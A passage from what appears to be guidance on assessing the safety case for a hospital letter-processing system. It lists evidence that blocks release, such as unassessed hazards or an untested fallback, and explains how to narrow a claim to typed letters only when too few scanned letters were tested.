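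| All open hazards and unanswered defeaters, with the name of whoever accepted each | A hazard that could kill or permanently injure someone has no assessment |
| A rehearsal of the fallback under a normal workload | The staff can't keep up, or nobody on duty can switch the component off |

Some findings can be resolved by narrowing the claim instead of halting the release. If the test contained too few scanned letters, the hospital can release the system for typed letters only, once a test has shown that the software sends every scan to the nurse. An assessor shouldn't accept a promise to collect the missing evidence after release, unless the fallback protects the affected patients in the meantime.
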